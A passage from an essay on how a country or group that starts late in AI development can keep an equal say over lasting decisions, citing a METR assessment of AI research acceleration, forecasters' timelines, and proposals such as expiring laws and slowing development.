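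Past leads have usually faded. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, mentions Britain's early monopoly on machinery, America's dominance in semiconductors and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 despite export controls. But a country can match its rival's best model and still have far fewer data centres and far less experience using AI.

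A group that starts late can also fall further behind in wealth even if its delay stays the same. Suppose a leader's wealth goes from 1 to 2 to 8 to 128 in successive years, and a follower takes the same path one year later. The leader is twice as rich as the follower in the second year, four times as rich in the third and sixteen times as rich in the fourth. The follower catches up only after growth slows.

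Sytsma also tested ways a follower could respond to a widening gap, including restricting the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. When restrictions began after the leader was already five times as rich, even strong ones prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the cases with an intelligence explosion. Starting earlier raised the success rate to about 25%. In cases without an intelligence explosion, strong restrictions succeeded 93% of the time and weak ones 30%, although there were only about eighty such cases.

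Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, though the gap between 93% and 30% shows that force can also matter a great deal. A follower that waits until it is certain it is falling behind may have waited too long. Its ability to influence early decisions is then especially valuable, because it may never have equal resources to contest them later.

### How fast AI is moving now

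The best recent evidence on pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

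The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how researchers analyze the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding the evidence is a sensible precaution if speed is dangerous, but it also makes it harder for rivals to catch up and for everyone else to judge how much time they have.

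Faster AI research makes a fast transition more likely, though forecasters disagree about how much, and doubling the pace of research doesn't double the pace of lasting decisions. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, now sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

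Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects slower change than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off runaway improvement in AI software over the next three years without a large increase in computing power. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

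The difference between these forecasts has only a modest effect in the illustrative model. Suppose the lasting decisions would be made within four years if there is an explosion, and over the fourteen years to 2040 otherwise. With t at 3 and r at 0.3, the late group has an equal say on 48% of decisions in the fast case and 85% in the slow one. A 20% chance of the fast case gives an average of 78%, and a 50% chance gives 66%. Even on Erdil's view, a late group has good reason to prepare for a fast transition, which would leave it without an equal say on about half of the decisions.

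### Do early effects wash out?

Another objection is that early decisions eventually stop mattering. Rulers die, their successors want something else, and new technologies and foreign rivals disrupt what earlier rulers built. MacAskill calls this the "wash out" objection. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but replies that the causes of that flux may end, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. People might live indefinitely, choose the values of the AI systems that succeed them, and eventually run out of major technologies to invent.

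The reply reasonably shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but most of these technologies don't exist yet. The evidence from referendums supports a more modest claim, since close votes still made a large difference to policy a century later. That is a very long time for a political effect to last, but far too short to support conclusions about the next million years.

A late group doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a twenty-year grid connection can determine which firms survive even if it is forgotten by 2100.

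*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series that includes his essay, gives a better reason for doubt, which is that nobody really knows what the world will be like after AGI. Signing a space treaty now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later help people write a better one. This is a reason not to make early decisions permanent, but a late group that waits for the better treaty also has to prevent others from taking the best places in space first.

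### Rules that expire and slower change

An end date can keep an early mistake from becoming permanent. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson likewise argued to Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

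Nineteen years could be much too long for a law to last in a fast transition. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, the law would stay in force through 190 years' worth of change. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after people have used a certain amount of computing power, so that it would come up for renewal sooner if AI development sped up.

Suppose half of the decisions in the four-year transition come up for renewal after the late group reaches parity, and the group then has an equal say on all of those. It can still reopen 30% of the rest. The share of all decisions on which it has an equal say rises from 48% to 74%. This works only if the early group doesn't control the proposals at renewal. If it does, it could get better terms by threatening to leave no rules in place.

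Slowing AI development is another remedy. If the same decisions took eight years instead of four, the late group would again have an equal say on 74% of them. Forethought thinks most political leaders would want to avoid an extremely fast transition, since people already in power have the most to lose from upheaval. The United States could, for example, limit how many power stations it builds each year and keep the limit only if China did the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that required safety tests could slow the fastest period, and that starting earlier might spread the same progress over more years.

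Each country would still be tempted to speed up secretly, and governments can monitor power stations much more easily than software improvements. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent model, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if their own systems were going wrong.

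For a late group, how people slow the transition matters as much as the delay itself. One Forethought proposal is for a single country or coalition to build a large lead and then use it to go slowly. If that doubled both the time for decisions, to eight years, and the time to parity, to six, the late group would be back at 48%. A yearly limit on new chips could have the same effect if most of the allowance went to the companies that already owned the most chips.
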